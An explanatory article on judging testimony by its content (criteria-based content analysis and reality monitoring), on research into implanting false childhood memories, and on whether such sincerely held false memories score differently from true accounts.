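# Sincere false memories and the limits of judging honesty from the content of a statement

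## What separates an honest mistake from a lie, and how do experts score a statement?

Statement analysis is a branch of forensic psychology that judges testimony by its content. An analyst reads an interview transcript and looks for features such as exact places and times, remembered conversation, or an admission of having forgotten something. The theory is that people who lived through an event describe it differently from people who did not. Psychologists developed the method for sexual abuse cases, in which courts often have little evidence beyond one person's word against another's. Criminal courts in several Western European countries accept it as expert evidence. Most research on the method concerns lies, but witnesses can also be wrong in good faith, and some sincerely remember events that never happened. Separate studies have examined whether analysts can identify statements based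 on these false memories.

Suppose a school secretary tells the police, "The caretaker took the cash box out of the office on Thursday." She may be right. She may be mistaken, because she saw another man in similar overalls, or because she heard colleagues discuss the theft until she could picture it. Or she may have taken the box herself and want the police to look elsewhere. Her sentence is the same in each case, but the answers to three questions differ.

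| | Did the event happen? | Does she believe it did? | Does she mean to mislead? |
|---|---|---|---|
| True account | Yes | Yes | No |
| Sincere error | No | Yes | No |
| Lie | Usually not | No | Yes |

A lie here means a statement the speaker believes to be false, made so that someone else will believe it. A sincere error is a false statement that the speaker believes to be true. The entry in the bottom row is "Usually not" because a liar can be right by accident. If the secretary invents the accusation to settle a grudge and the caretaker happens to be the thief, she has still lied.

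The table also shows why judging a transcript is difficult. A sincere error has the same first answer as most lies, but the same second and third answers as the truth. If the features an analyst looks for depend on whether the event happened, errors and lies should both score low. If they depend on whether the speaker has something to hide, errors should score like true statements.

### The Undeutsch hypothesis

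Researchers turned to the content of statements partly because other ways of judging honesty worked poorly. Oberlader, Naefgen and colleagues (2016) report in *Validity of Content-Based Techniques to Distinguish True and Fabricated Statements* that people judge truthfulness barely better than chance and that studies of gesture, gaze and voice have found few dependable signs of lying. Germany's Federal Court of Justice rejected the polygraph as criminal evidence in 1998.

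The content approach is older than most of that research. According to Vrij, Granhag and colleagues (2022), in *Verbal Lie Detection*, scholars in Sweden and Germany studied from the 1950s onwards what made a child's testimony credible in trials for sexual offences. Independent evidence was often missing, and adults tended to mistrust children. The approach rests on the Undeutsch hypothesis, named after the German psychologist Udo Undeutsch, that accounts of experienced events differ in content and quality from invented ones. Several practitioners drew up lists of such features, and in 1989 Max Steller and Günter Köhnken merged them into the 19 features of criteria-based content analysis, or CBCA. The list came out of practical experience, and Iffland, Volz and Gubi-Kelm (2024), in *Proposing immersive virtual reality scenarios for validating verbal content analysis methods*, point out that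 it was not originally derived from theory.

Authors also word the hypothesis differently. Godoy-Cervera and Higueras (2005), in *Criteria-Based Content Analysis (CBCA) in Statement Credibility Assessment*, contrast testimony about real events with testimony about imagined ones. Amado, Arce and Fariña contrast real-life memories with "fabricated or fictitious accounts". The wording hardly matters for a secretary who lies, but it matters a good deal for one who sincerely remembers a theft she never saw, because she has imagined the event without making anything up.

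Köhnken later proposed two reasons why the hypothesis might hold. The first is that lying takes more mental effort. A liar has to invent a story, remember it, repeat it perhaps months later, extend it when an unexpected question comes, and remember the additions, while a truthful witness only has to recall. Iffland and colleagues explain that the truthful witness draws on episodic memory, the memory of particular events, while the liar has to rely on general knowledge of how such events usually go, which makes the account vague and typical. The second reason is self-presentation. Liars worry about looking honest and leave out whatever they think sounds suspicious, such as corrections or admissions that they have forgotten something, while truthful people tend to take their credibility for granted.

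An experiment that Vrij and colleagues describe isolates that second reason. Truth tellers and liars went on the same mission, and the liars had instructions to lie only about why they had gone. The interviewer asked only what they had done, so the liars could answer truthfully, but they still gave fewer details. They had nothing to invent, so the difficulty of inventing a story cannot explain the gap. At least some of the lack of detail in lies therefore comes from holding back, and a person who believes her own account has no such reason to hold back.

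### The 19 criteria and how raters score them

Blandon-Gitlin, Pezdek and colleagues (2009) group the first 18 criteria by why we would expect them in a true account. Criteria 1 to 3 describe the statement as a whole, 4 to 13 cover what a person can report, and 14 to 18 cover what a person is willing to report. The table below uses the finer grouping in Godoy-Cervera and Higueras. The examples are remarks invented for the secretary.

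| Group | Criterion | What it might look like |
|---|---|---|
| General characteristics | 1. Logical structure | The parts of her story fit together |
| | 2. Unstructured production | She begins in the middle and goes back to explain why she was there |
| | 3. Quantity of details | She describes the room, the people and the objects |
| Specific content | 4. Contextual embedding | "It was just after the cleaners left" |
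| | 5. Description of interactions | "I stepped aside, so he nodded and went past" |
| | 6. Reproduction of conversation | "He said, 'Mind the wet floor'" |
| | 7. Unexpected complications | "Then his phone rang and he nearly dropped it" |
| Peculiarities of content | 8. Unusual details | "He had wrapped the box in a tea towel" |
| | 9. Superfluous details | "The corridor smelled of paint" |
| | 10. Accurately reported details misunderstood | "He had a torch with a purple light", from someone who does not know that such lamps show up marked banknotes |
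| | 11. Related external associations | "He once told me about a theft at his old job" |
| | 12. Speaker's own mental state | "I felt sick" |
| | 13. Accused's mental state | "He looked nervous" |
| Motivation-related content | 14. Spontaneous corrections | "The left door. Sorry, the right" |
| | 15. Admitting lack of memory | "I can't remember his shoes" |
| | 16. Raising doubts about one's own testimony | "I know this sounds unlikely" |
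| | 17. Self-deprecation | "I was a coward not to speak up" |
| | 18. Pardoning the accused | "I don't blame him, he has debts" |
| Elements of the offence | 19. Details specific to the offence | "He took a few notes and put the rest back", a pattern an investigator might recognise from other workplace thefts |

Some of these criteria appear far more often than others. *Sensory information in children's statements of sexual abuse* covers 96 statements, of which experts had judged 62 credible and 34 not. Raters found a good quantity of detail in 89% of the credible statements and 53% of the others. Admitted gaps in memory, one of the best-known criteria, appeared in 27% of each group. Because the statements were grouped by the experts' judgments, the figures show which features accompany an expert's belief, and only indirectly which ones accompany the truth.

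Steller proposed scoring each criterion 0 if absent, 1 if present and 2 if strongly present, which gives a maximum of 38. Some researchers score only presence or absence, while others use seven-point scales or count every occurrence. Vrij and colleagues know of no study that has tested whether the choice of scoring method affects accuracy.

Here is a longer version of the secretary's statement, also invented:

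> I'd gone back up for my umbrella, so it was about six. He was coming out of the office with the cash box under his arm. I said, "Are you still here?" and he said, "Just locking up." Then the lid came open on the stairs and there were coins everywhere, and I helped him pick them up. That was Wednesday. No, Thursday, because the bins were out. I don't remember if he had his coat on.

A rater might give contextual embedding a 2, since the umbrella, the hour and the stairs all tie the event to an ordinary evening. Reproduction of conversation gets a 1 for a single short exchange, and the spilled coins get a 2 as an unexpected complication. The forgotten coat gets a 1 for admitted lack of memory. The speaker's mental state gets a 0, because she reports no thoughts or feelings. The total is 6 out of 10 on these five criteria. A second rater could reasonably reach 5 or 7, since raters may disagree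 about whether one question and one answer count as a conversation. Oberlader and colleagues raise a similar doubt about how many actions and reactions a rater needs to see before counting an interaction.

There is also no agreed score at which a statement counts as truthful. Landry and Brigham proposed in 1992 that meeting five criteria should be enough. According to Godoy-Cervera and Higueras, when Ruby and Brigham applied that rule in 1998, it accepted 89% of the true accounts and 92% of the false ones. Stricter rules rejected more of the false accounts but also more of the true ones.

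Many practitioners would say that using a pass mark misunderstands the method. They count a criterion that is present as evidence that the person experienced the event, but they don't count a missing criterion as evidence of invention, since a witness to a simple event may have little to report. They also ask how good a statement this person could have made up, given her age, her verbal ability and the time that has passed. They do this as part of a wider procedure called statement validity assessment (SVA), which also considers the case file and the interview.

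The scores need that context because they depend on much more than whether a statement is true. Older children score higher than younger ones. In a study of 94 children described by Godoy-Cervera and Higueras, familiarity with the type of event affected the score more than whether the event had happened. Coaching also raises liars' scores, although Oberlader and colleagues cite a study in which coached participants failed to produce unusual details, complications or misunderstood details even when explicitly told to include them.

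### Reality monitoring

The second set of criteria began as a theory of how people tell whether they remember something they saw or something they only thought of. In 1981 the American psychologists Marcia Johnson and Carol Raye argued that perceiving an event leaves sensory information in memory (sights, sounds, smells, tastes, touch), along with information about place, time and feelings, while imagining an event leaves traces of the thinking that produced it. Johnson and her collaborators later built the Memory Characteristics Questionnaire, in which people rate such qualities in their own memories on 39 items.

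Around 1990, lie researchers began applying the theory to other people's statements, assuming that truth-tellers recall an experience, while liars recall something they imagined. The resulting sets of criteria are all called reality monitoring (RM), but there is no standard list. A common version, from the psychologist Siegfried Sporer, has eight criteria: clarity, sensory information, spatial information, time information, emotion, how easily a reader can reconstruct the event, realism, and cognitive operations, meaning signs of reasoning such as "it must have been dark by then". A shorter version counts only visual, auditory, spatial and temporal details.

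The two methods overlap considerably. The time and place details that RM counts are what CBCA calls contextual embedding, and a quoted remark can count as auditory detail in RM and as reproduced conversation in CBCA. RM counts every sensory detail, while CBCA counts only those that fit its criteria. RM is generally easier to apply. Raters learn it in a few hours, whereas Vrij and colleagues cite a recommended three-week course for the full SVA procedure. However, they know of no practitioners who use RM, so it remains mostly a research tool.

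Unlike CBCA, RM has a criterion that counts against the speaker. In the secretary's statement, the line "No, Thursday, because the bins were out" raises her score under CBCA because it is a spontaneous correction. Under RM, the second half counts as a sign of imagination because she works out the day from the bins instead of simply recalling it. The two lists conflict over reported thoughts for the same reason.

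### How well the methods tell truth from invention

Oberlader and colleagues pooled 56 studies of CBCA and RM in 2016 and found an effect of g = 1.03. Here g is the difference between the average scores of true and fabricated accounts, measured in standard deviations, and by convention anything above 0.8 is large. The team later noticed that it had entered one study twice. The correction notice, *Validity of content-based techniques to distinguish true and fabricated statements (2019)*, gives a corrected effect of 0.98 across 55 studies, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.75 to 1.22.

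A gap of that size still leaves many errors. If scores in both groups follow bell curves of equal width, a threshold halfway between the two averages classifies a share Φ(g/2) of statements correctly, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For g = 0.98, that is about 69%. Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. According to Brennen and Magnussen (2022), in *The Science of Lie Detection by Verbal Cues*, an examiner who wants to catch 95% of lies will also call 75% of true statements lies, and one who wants to misjudge only 1% of true statements will catch fewer than 9% of lies.

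The effect of 0.98 is probably too high, because studies with weak results may never reach a journal. The 2016 analysis used a standard technique with two algorithms to estimate how many studies were missing. One algorithm found none, and the other found 14 and lowered the effect to 0.58, or about 61% correct by the same arithmetic. The team treated 0.58 as a lower bound because it had already included unpublished work. Individual effects also ranged from slightly below zero to more than 3.6, so any average is hard to apply to a single witness.

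The statistical method also inflated the reported accuracy. Many of the studies used discriminant analysis, which finds the weighting of criteria that best separates the statements it was fitted to. Only three of 22 such studies corrected for the resulting overestimate. Brennen and Magnussen cite work suggesting that confusing the best possible statistical sorting with what human judges achieve has overstated accuracy by about 12 points, so that 70% would become 58%.

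In 2021 Oberlader's group published an extended meta-analysis that corrected for research bias. Iffland and colleagues quote its conclusion that CBCA "works more or less well", and Brennen and Magnussen consider it markedly less positive than the first meta-analysis.

Meta-analyses of simple total scores find smaller effects to begin with. Vrij and colleagues report d = 0.55 for CBCA with adults' statements and 0.78 with children's (d is nearly the same measure as g). The total separated true from false statements better than any single criterion. In adults, the criteria that liars supposedly find hard to invent averaged 0.29, while those they supposedly avoid for fear of sounding suspicious averaged 0.13. *The Strategic Meaning of CBCA Criteria From the Perspective of Deceivers* argues that a simple total may understate how well the method works because it weights every criterion equally.

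The broadest evidence on RM comes from *Reality Monitoring* (Gancedo, Fariña and colleagues, 2021), which combines 40 studies. The total RM score separated accounts of perceived and invented events with an effect of d = 0.54, less than half the 1.26 found in the 2016 analysis of ten studies. Gancedo and colleagues estimate that about 29% of invented accounts would score above the average true one. Among the main criteria, time information separated the accounts best (d = 0.51), and it is the only one whose effect they expect to keep the same direction in nearly all studies. Emotional detail made almost no difference (d = 0.02).

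Traces of reasoning, the one criterion meant to count against the speaker, hardly worked. They were more common in invented accounts, but only by 0.11, and in children they were more common in accounts of real events. The secretary should probably not lose much credit for her remark about the bins.

For adults, a gap of about half a standard deviation seems a fairer summary of either method than the 0.98 figure. The difference between groups is real, but it is a weak basis for judging one person.

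All these figures also depend on how researchers obtained their true and false statements. In the laboratory, they typically ask some participants to recount a real event and others to make one up. The truth is usually known, but the stakes are low. Field studies use real cases and must rely on confessions or verdicts, which the testimony itself can influence. A suspect facing a detailed and convincing accuser has more reason to confess, so a statement can be classified as true partly because it was detailed and convincing.

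In these studies, the false statements are almost always deliberate inventions. The 2016 analysis by Oberlader and colleagues included only studies with a group of truth tellers and a group of liars, and Gancedo and colleagues required a comparison of perceived with invented events. Oberlader and colleagues excluded studies of suggested memories, which are memories of events that other people led the speaker to believe in. They reasoned that these memories, like lies, do not come from experience, but that the speaker does not produce them on purpose and feels no need to manage an impression, so CBCA and RM cannot separate them from true ones. They kept the field studies but conceded that some of the witnesses might have been under suggestive influence. The field data may therefore include an unknown number of honest mistakes, counted as truths or as lies.

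Godoy-Cervera and Higueras had claimed more for the method eleven years earlier, describing CBCA as a way to establish whether an account comes from memory or from "invention, fantasy or the influence of another person". The accuracy figures for lies don't measure how well CBCA detects another person's influence.

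## How do people come to remember events that never happened?

Psychologists study how one person can influence another's memory by trying to create false memories in experiments. They began in the 1990s, out of concern that some therapists were leading patients to "recover" memories of childhood abuse that had never taken place. A false memory is an experience of remembering an event, or part of one, that did not happen. Remembering an event is more than believing it happened. People believe they were born, for example, but don't remember it. Much of the argument about these experiments is over whether participants remember the false event or only believe it happened.

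### The implantation method

The best-known experiment is the "lost in the mall" study, which the American psychologists Elizabeth Loftus and Jacqueline Pickrell published in 1995. Many later studies follow its procedure, which Drouin, Ross and Cornelius (2025), in *Current state of 'lost in the mall'*, describe in detail:

1. A parent or adult sibling described real events from the participant's early childhood and confirmed that the participant had never been lost in a mall at about the age of five.
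2. The researchers wrote a booklet of four short stories, three true and one false. In the false one, the child got lost in a mall or department store, cried, met an elderly woman who helped, and rejoined the family. The relative had also told the researchers where the family usually shopped and who went along, so the story fitted the participant's life.
3. The participant read all four stories and wrote down what they remembered of each, or that they remembered nothing.
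4. One to two weeks later, a researcher interviewed the participant about every story, asked for as much detail as possible, and asked how clear each memory was.
5. After another week or two, the researcher held a second interview, then revealed that one story was false and asked the participant to guess which.

In Loftus and Pickrell's study, six of the 24 participants (25%) reported remembering all or part of the false event. Murphy, Dawson and colleagues (2023), in *Lost in the Mall Again*, point out that Loftus and Pickrell offered this as proof that such memories can exist and said they could not estimate how many people are susceptible.

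Murphy and colleagues repeated the experiment in Ireland with 123 people. In one participant's false story, they were five years old and ran ahead to choose sweets in a supermarket in the town of Charleville. The interviewers were friendly but kept asking, with prompts such as "Think about it a bit more, it might come back to you". Researchers who classified the answers found some memory of the false event in 15% of the booklets, 19% of the first interviews and 35% of the second. In the original study, the rate had stayed about the same across the three stages. Murphy and colleagues suspect that theirs rose because they had trained their interviewers to encourage imagining and speculation.

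One of their transcripts shows such a memory developing. The participant remembered nothing at the first interview, but at the second described running down some stairs into a clothes shop and staying with a kind old woman who had grey hair and a navy skirt. The standard false story includes an elderly woman but no skirt, and the participant thought it "weird" to remember one. The participant could not recall being reunited with their mother but said, "I mean I obviously was." The account contains an odd detail and an admitted gap, both of which count in a speaker's favour under CBCA.

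Other researchers have used different false events or stronger persuasion. Kimberley Wade, a memory researcher at the University of Warwick, and her colleagues edited participants' childhood photographs to show them riding in a hot air balloon. After three interviews, half of the 20 students had a clear or partial memory of the ride. Ira Hyman and Joel Pentland told students that as children they had knocked over a punch bowl at a wedding. Of the students who only thought about the event, 12% came to remember some of it, compared with 36% of those the researchers guided through picturing it.

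### From a suggestion to a memory

The usual explanation for these results is a failure of source monitoring, the process of working out where something in one's mind came from. This includes reality monitoring but also covers things a person heard from someone else or saw in a photograph. Scoboria, Wade and colleagues (2016), in *A Mega-analysis of Memory Reports from Eight Peer-reviewed False Memory Implantation Studies*, explain that people judge whether a thought or image resembles a genuine memory. Traces of thinking in an imagined scene can reveal that it was imagined, but not always.

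The implantation method weakens this check in several ways. Guided imagery adds the sights and sounds that people expect in a real memory. The relative's supposed testimony may lead them to accept weaker evidence than usual. The familiar shop and family members provide real details for the scene.

In the model that Drouin and colleagues attribute to Giuliana Mazzoni and her co-workers, a person first finds an event plausible, then comes to believe that it probably happened, and then mistakes thoughts or images of it for memories. Suppose the secretary from the previous section was at home when the cash box disappeared. Her colleagues are sure that the caretaker took it, and one insists, wrongly, that she was still in the building. She finds the story plausible, and after a few conversations she believes it. She begins to picture the caretaker on the stairs, using her real memories of the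 stairs and of his overalls. Weeks later the picture comes to mind quickly and in detail, and she no longer connects it with those conversations, so she concludes that she saw him.

There is some evidence for each step. Kathy Pezdek and her colleagues suggested two childhood events to 20 teenagers and young adults, one plausible (getting lost in a mall) and one implausible (receiving an enema). Three of them recalled getting lost, and none recalled the enema. The sample was tiny, and Scoboria and colleagues note that siblings, not trained researchers, did the interviewing. *Creating Memories for False Autobiographical Events in Childhood* (Brewin and Andrews, 2016) cites other work in which researchers told people that events such as enemas were very common when they were children. This made people more willing to believe that such an event had happened to them but did not give them memories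 of it, so belief can change without a memory forming. Images can also form without belief, since some participants describe the suggested scene vividly and still say that they don't remember it.

A person who has completed all the steps is sincere, because she has judged her memory as people ordinarily do and concluded that it is real. Shaw and Porter (2015), in *Constructing Rich False Memories of Committing Crime*, mention that such memories are known as "honest lies", but they are not lies under the definition used here.

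Sincere people can still have doubts. Murphy and colleagues asked participants how willing they would be to testify in court that each event had happened, on a scale from 1 to 10. Those who said they remembered the false event gave it 5.3 on average, against 7.2 for the true events. When the researchers revealed that one of the four stories was false, 85% of all participants correctly identified it. This is weaker evidence against the method than it looks, partly because the researchers made unsure participants guess. Many of the true events were also family stories that people had heard often, so they could find the false one by elimination. A person can also sincerely believe a story until she learns that one of the four is invented.

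### How common are complete false memories?

Researchers agree that suggestion can produce false memories but have argued for years about how often it produces complete ones, mostly because they differ on what to count as a complete false memory.

Brewin and Andrews reviewed 22 sets of data from studies that tried to implant false memories. They distinguished believing that an event happened, having an experience such as a visual image of it, and being confident that the image is a true record. On the loosest definition, which includes vague images and speculation, an average of 47% of participants had some experience of remembering the false event. Leaving out images that people did not take for memories lowered the average to about 25%, and also requiring some evidence of confidence lowered it to 15%. Few studies recorded everything needed for all three counts, so each average comes from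 a different mix of studies, which may explain part of the drop.

The distinction between belief and memory matters because people use the word "remember" loosely. Brewin and Andrews describe a study in which two-thirds of the participants seemed to say they remembered film of the assassination of the Dutch politician Pim Fortuyn, though no such film exists. When the researchers questioned them in more detail, 80% of these statements turned out to express beliefs rather than memories.

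Scoboria and colleagues obtained the original transcripts of 423 reports of false events from eight published studies. Trained raters scored every report on the same features, including how far the person accepted the suggestion, how much they added to it, and how much imagery they described.

| Category | What the transcript showed | Share of reports |
|---|---|---|
| Robust false memory | High acceptance, with at least moderate imagery and added detail | 11.1% |
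| Full false memory | Moderate acceptance, with at least moderate imagery and added detail | 10.8% |
| Partial false memory | Moderate acceptance, with some imagery and some added detail | 8.5% |
| Accepted | Some acceptance, but too little for a memory | 23.0% |
| Rejected | Strong imagery, but the person denied remembering the event | 10.4% |
| No memory | No sign of acceptance or memory | 36.2% |

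The first three rows add up to 30.4%, twice the strict figure from Brewin and Andrews, but the two teams' estimates are closer than this makes them look. In *False Memories and Free Speech*, their reply to critics, Andrews and Brewin (2016) point out that their 15% falls between the rate for robust memories alone and the rate for the two strongest categories together. The published rates are 11% and 22%.

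Scoboria and colleagues object to treating 15% as a general limit because some experiments included conditions that the researchers expected to produce few false memories. Rates also rose with the strength of the persuasion. When a study used personal details and guided imagery, and gave participants a written story without a photograph of the event, 46% formed a false memory, compared with 26% in all other conditions. This comparison is suggestive at best, because participants were not randomly assigned to these combinations and the studies differed in other ways.

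Andrews and Brewin answer that the higher figures include experiences that participants themselves do not consider memories. They reanalysed a study in which both observers and participants judged whether there was a memory. Participants reported no memory in 41% of the cases where observers saw one, but reported a memory in only 9% of the cases where observers saw none. If the same pattern holds in other studies, observers are counting too many false memories.

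The results from Scoboria and colleagues suggest that overcounting of false memories is likely to occur in the partial category. In the full and robust categories, 91% of the reports contained an explicit statement of remembering, compared with only 36% of the partial ones. The "partial" label is therefore much weaker evidence that a person experiences remembering, so a rate that combines partial with full memories should carry less weight.

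### Memories of committing a crime

By far the highest rate of false memories came from *Constructing Rich False Memories of Committing Crime*, which reported that 70% of the students who were falsely told they had committed a crime came to remember committing it. The researchers told each of these students that they had committed a theft, an assault or an assault with a weapon between the ages of 11 and 14, and that the police had been involved. The interviewers used tactics known to produce false confessions. They pretended to have further information, left long silences, presented the supposed evidence as beyond dispute, and guided the students through imagining the crime.

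The dispute over this figure concerns how the students' accounts were coded. *Psychologists clash over how easy it is to implant false memories* (Oxenham, 2018) describes the main criteria. The student had to give a basic account of the event, supply at least ten details, and later say yes when asked whether they had believed the event really happened. Wade objected that these criteria count guesses as details. A student might say that a classmate was probably wearing a red T-shirt, as he often did, and that the event must have happened on the student's own street. By Wade's count, that remark yields six details, even if the student then says they don't remember the event at all.

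Wade and two colleagues recoded the transcripts. Using Shaw and Porter's criteria, they again classified 70% of the students as having false memories of a crime, but two established schemes that separate memory from belief gave 30% and 26%. According to Oxenham, under the first of these schemes a further 43% showed signs of believing in the crime without remembering it. Julia Shaw replied that she had chosen different criteria on purpose, and that under any of the schemes a significant number of students had come to believe in a crime that never happened.

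That reply is partly right about sincerity, because a student who believes the accusation is sincere with or without a memory. But the belief was often weak. Brewin and Andrews report that students' average confidence in their false memories was no higher than 2.86 on a seven-point scale. They also doubt that every event was false, since the published examples resemble ordinary teenage scuffles and almost half of young people in one British survey admitted to at least one criminal act.

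The original article also contained statistical errors, which Nicholas Brown and James Heathers found while testing a method for spotting inconsistent results. Shaw attributed them to imprecise rounding and cells missing from a spreadsheet calculation. The journal published a *Corrigendum* (2018) that April. Oxenham reports that the errors do not affect the main result, so only the recoding supports the figure of 26% to 30%.

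### The 2023 replication and its reanalysis

Murphy and colleagues wanted to find out whether people with implanted memories would themselves say they remembered the events. Before revealing the deception, they asked participants whether they remembered each event and, if not, whether they believed it had happened. Their answers differed considerably from the coders' judgments of the same people.

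| Who judged | Strongest category | Middle category | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coders | Full memory: 8% | Partial memory: 27% | 65% |
| Participants | "I remember it": 14% | Belief without memory: 52% | 34% |

The coders did not always agree with each other either. The kappa between them was 0.60, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The kappa between coders and participants was 0.46. The most common outcome was belief without memory, which the coding scheme had no category for.

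The 14% amounts to 17 people, eight of whom had already reported a memory in the booklet, before any interview. Some of the eight may have been remembering a real event. The researchers excluded another 63 people, a third of everyone who began the study, because a relative said the person might once have been lost in a shopping centre. If so many relatives remembered such an event, a few other relatives had probably forgotten one. Murphy and colleagues identified three participants who reported a memory from the booklet stage onwards and still did so after learning of the deception. Leaving them out lowers the coders' rate from 35% to 33%.

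In *Lost in the Mall?*, Andrews and Brewin, who had reviewed the earlier studies, reanalysed the 43 transcripts in which the coders had found a memory. They looked for six core details of the false story: being lost for an extended time, crying, the large shop, the elderly woman, the reunion and the child's age. Szojka, Block and La Rooy (2025), in *Is It Time to Leave the Shopping Mall Behind?*, report that participants explicitly recalled an average of 1.47 of the six. None of the ten people coded as having full memories recalled more than four. Two of those ten did not explicitly recall being lost, nor did 58% of the partial group. About half of both groups also mentioned a similar event that may have been real, such as getting lost in another shop.

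After excluding participants on these grounds, Andrews and Brewin arrived at a rate of 4%. Royal Holloway's *New research interrogates implanting and judgements of false memory*, a university announcement, puts the conclusion more strongly, claiming that none of the participants reported an entirely false memory and that half of those with supposed false memories "had actually been lost before". The second claim goes too far, because the transcripts show only that these people described something similar, and nobody checked whether it had happened.

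*Still Lost in the Mall*, a reply by Wade, Loftus and others, argues that people always rebuild memories from several sources, so a false memory should contain pieces of real ones. Gillian Murphy and Ciara Greene, who led the replication, replied separately. According to a summary by Drouin and colleagues, they consider the six details badly chosen. For instance, nobody with a full memory mentioned being five years old, but people rarely state their age when telling childhood stories. The count also gives the child's age the same weight as being lost.

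The replies are convincing on the 4% figure, because few true memories would pass a test that requires most of the details in somebody else's version and allows no overlap with other experiences. They are less convincing on the partial memories. Someone who remembers a kind old woman but not being lost has at most a fragment of the suggested event, and that describes more than half of the partial group. The reanalysis is also weakened by low agreement between its coders, which Szojka and colleagues note fell as low as 0.49.

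The 8% with full memories and the 14% who said they remembered are probably the most useful figures from this experiment, though a few of those memories may have been real. The figures apply to one mild, common event and a few weeks of suggestion. Researchers disagree about whether real life is more or less persuasive than the laboratory. Scoboria and colleagues consider the laboratory pressure brief and relatively mild compared with some therapies. Andrews and Brewin reply that a therapist, unlike the experimenters, cannot present the word of a trusted relative who was there. They think there is not yet enough evidence to say which setting produces more false memories.

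### Remembering, believing and going along

Participants may also go along with the interviewer without remembering the event or believing it happened. Scoboria and colleagues warn that saying "I remember" does not prove that a person has a memory, just as saying "I confess" does not prove that a suspect believes he is guilty. A student who wants to be helpful may agree with the researcher and add a plausible detail.

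A suggested account can therefore come from a person who remembers the event, one who only believes it happened, or one who is only complying with the suggestion. Only the first two are sincere. Many studies group some or all of these people under the label "false memory", which makes the content of their statements hard to interpret. Believers have no scene to describe and may fill the gap with reasoning, such as supposing that their mother must have been upset. Under reality monitoring, such reasoning counts as a sign of imagination. Compliers who add details know they are making them up, as liars do. If accounts from a mixed group score lower on average than true ones, the believers and compliers may have lowered the average, and genuine false memories might score as high as true ones.

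The coding rules can also push scores the other way. Shaw and Porter required ten details before they would count a false memory, and Scoboria and colleagues required imagery and added detail. These requirements are close to the qualities that raise scores on CBCA and reality monitoring. Counting only detailed accounts as false memories therefore makes them more likely to look like true ones.

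## How do implanted memories in adults score on criteria-based content analysis?

People who talk at length tend to score higher on CBCA, whatever they are describing, because a longer account has more chances to meet the criteria. So the fairest way to score a false memory is to compare several accounts from the same person (one true, one false but sincerely believed, and one made up). Researchers have seldom done this with adults.

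### Real, implanted and made-up childhood events

Stephen Porter ran the first large experiment of this kind as a doctoral student at the University of British Columbia and published it in 1999 with Yuille and Lehman. Porter describes it in the thesis *An architectual mind*. Parents first reported whether their child had been through any of six kinds of distressing event between the ages of 4 and 10, such as a serious animal attack, a medical procedure or getting lost. Interviewers then met 77 participants three times at weekly intervals. In the first interview, they asked about one real event and one that had never happened, presenting both as true and giving four clues for each: the participant's age, the place, the time of year and the people present. In the next two, they returned to the false event, guided participants through imagining it, and told them to try to recall it every day.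 At the end, participants had to make up a memory from another event category, with four clues, some time to prepare and a cash incentive.

Twenty people (26%) formed a complete memory of the false event, and another 23 recalled part of it. Seven of the twenty falsely remembered an animal attack.

Porter then compared the accounts on a set of measures that was not a full CBCA. In *Criteria-based Content Analysis of True and Suggested Accounts of Events*, Blandón-Gitlin, Pezdek and colleagues (2009) describe the measures as a mixture of criteria from different techniques, only a few of them from CBCA. They write that the implanted accounts had as many details as the true ones but were less coherent. But Porter reports in the thesis that implanted memories were less vivid and less detailed than both the real and the made-up ones, and that participants were less confident in them. The implanted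 memories did resemble the others in their sensory components, which may be why they were later described as equally detailed. The thesis is the better authority on the amount of detail because Porter analysed the data.

The implanted accounts fell short even though the procedure favoured them. Brewin and Andrews report that a memory counted as complete only if it included information beyond what the interviewer had supplied, so Porter had already excluded the barest accounts. Participants also worked on the false event for two weeks but described the real one only in the first interview.

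The memories that participants deliberately made up were vivid and detailed, and participants said they were very confident in them. But they repeated details more than when describing real memories, and were less willing to admit forgetting something. A rater who judged only by the amount of detail would have trusted these inventions more than the sincere false memories.

### Scoring the slime prank

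Blandón-Gitlin and colleagues applied CBCA in two experiments. The first used transcripts from *True Photographs and False Memories* (Lindsay, Hagen and colleagues, 2004). Lindsay's team asked 45 Canadian undergraduates to recall three events from primary school, two real and one false. In the false event, the participant and a friend had slipped Slime, a brightly coloured toy gel, into their teacher's desk in Grade 1 or 2 and had to sit facing a wall for half an hour. The story used the real teacher's name. The researchers gave 23 of the students, chosen at random, their class photograph from that year. All the students tried to remember the prank every day for a week, with a telephone call halfway through to encourage them.

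In the second interview, 65% of the students with a photograph and 23% of those without one reported memories of the prank. Two judges sorted the transcripts and counted a report as a memory only if the person seemed to believe they were remembering the event. If someone described images but did not seem to take them for memories, the judges put the report in a separate category. They agreed on 42 of the 45 reports from the first interview and 44 from the second.

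The students' ratings matched this sorting. Those with memories of the prank rated it about as highly as their real events for reliving, remembering and confidence. Students with only images gave ratings closer to those of students who had recalled nothing, and Lindsay and colleagues concluded that images alone should not count as a false memory. When told that one event was false, all but three students picked the prank, which was easy to guess because it was the only event they had worked on that week. Many were still surprised to learn that they were right. One said, "No way! I remember it! That is so weird!" The students with memories of the prank are therefore probably as close to sincere error as a laboratory can get.

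Blandón-Gitlin and colleagues compared each student's account of the prank with the same student's account of a real event from Grade 3 or 4. They used accounts from 21 students with memories of the prank (the full group) and seven with images only (the partial group). The two raters had trained with John Yuille, a prominent CBCA researcher and Porter's co-author, and had used the method in Canadian legal cases. They knew that some of the events had happened and others had not, but they did not know the purpose of the study. They scored 16 criteria from 0 to 2, for a maximum of 32, and omitted self-deprecation and pardoning the accused, which did not fit these events. One of the 16, accurately reported details that the speaker misunderstood, never appeared.

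True accounts averaged 13.06 and suggested ones 10.33. A gap that large would arise by chance about once in a hundred times if the two kinds of account scored the same. These averages give the group of seven students who had only images the same weight as the group of 21 who had memories. Weighting every student equally reduces the gap from 2.7 points to about 1.8.

The gap between true and suggested accounts was much larger in the partial group than in the full group. In the partial group, true accounts averaged 12.50 and suggested ones 7.86, but with only seven people this difference was not statistically significant (p = .07). In the full group, the averages were 13.62 and 12.81, and the difference was also not significant (p = .13). That difference of 0.8 points is less than the secretary in the first section gained by admitting that she could not remember the caretaker's coat. The accounts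 did not differ in length, so length cannot explain the scores.

Blandón-Gitlin and colleagues suggest that people build false memories partly from related events that really happened, and that people with full memories do this more. The slime story included a real classroom and a real teacher, and about three-quarters of the students with full memories also had the class photograph. Lindsay and colleagues thought the photograph might help students speculate about which classmate had been their accomplice.

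How the researchers formed the groups probably also explains part of the result. The full and partial groups differed by only about one point in their true accounts but by five in their suggested ones. Because the judges sorted the students by their transcripts, they may have put a student who had a full memory but described it in little detail into another group.

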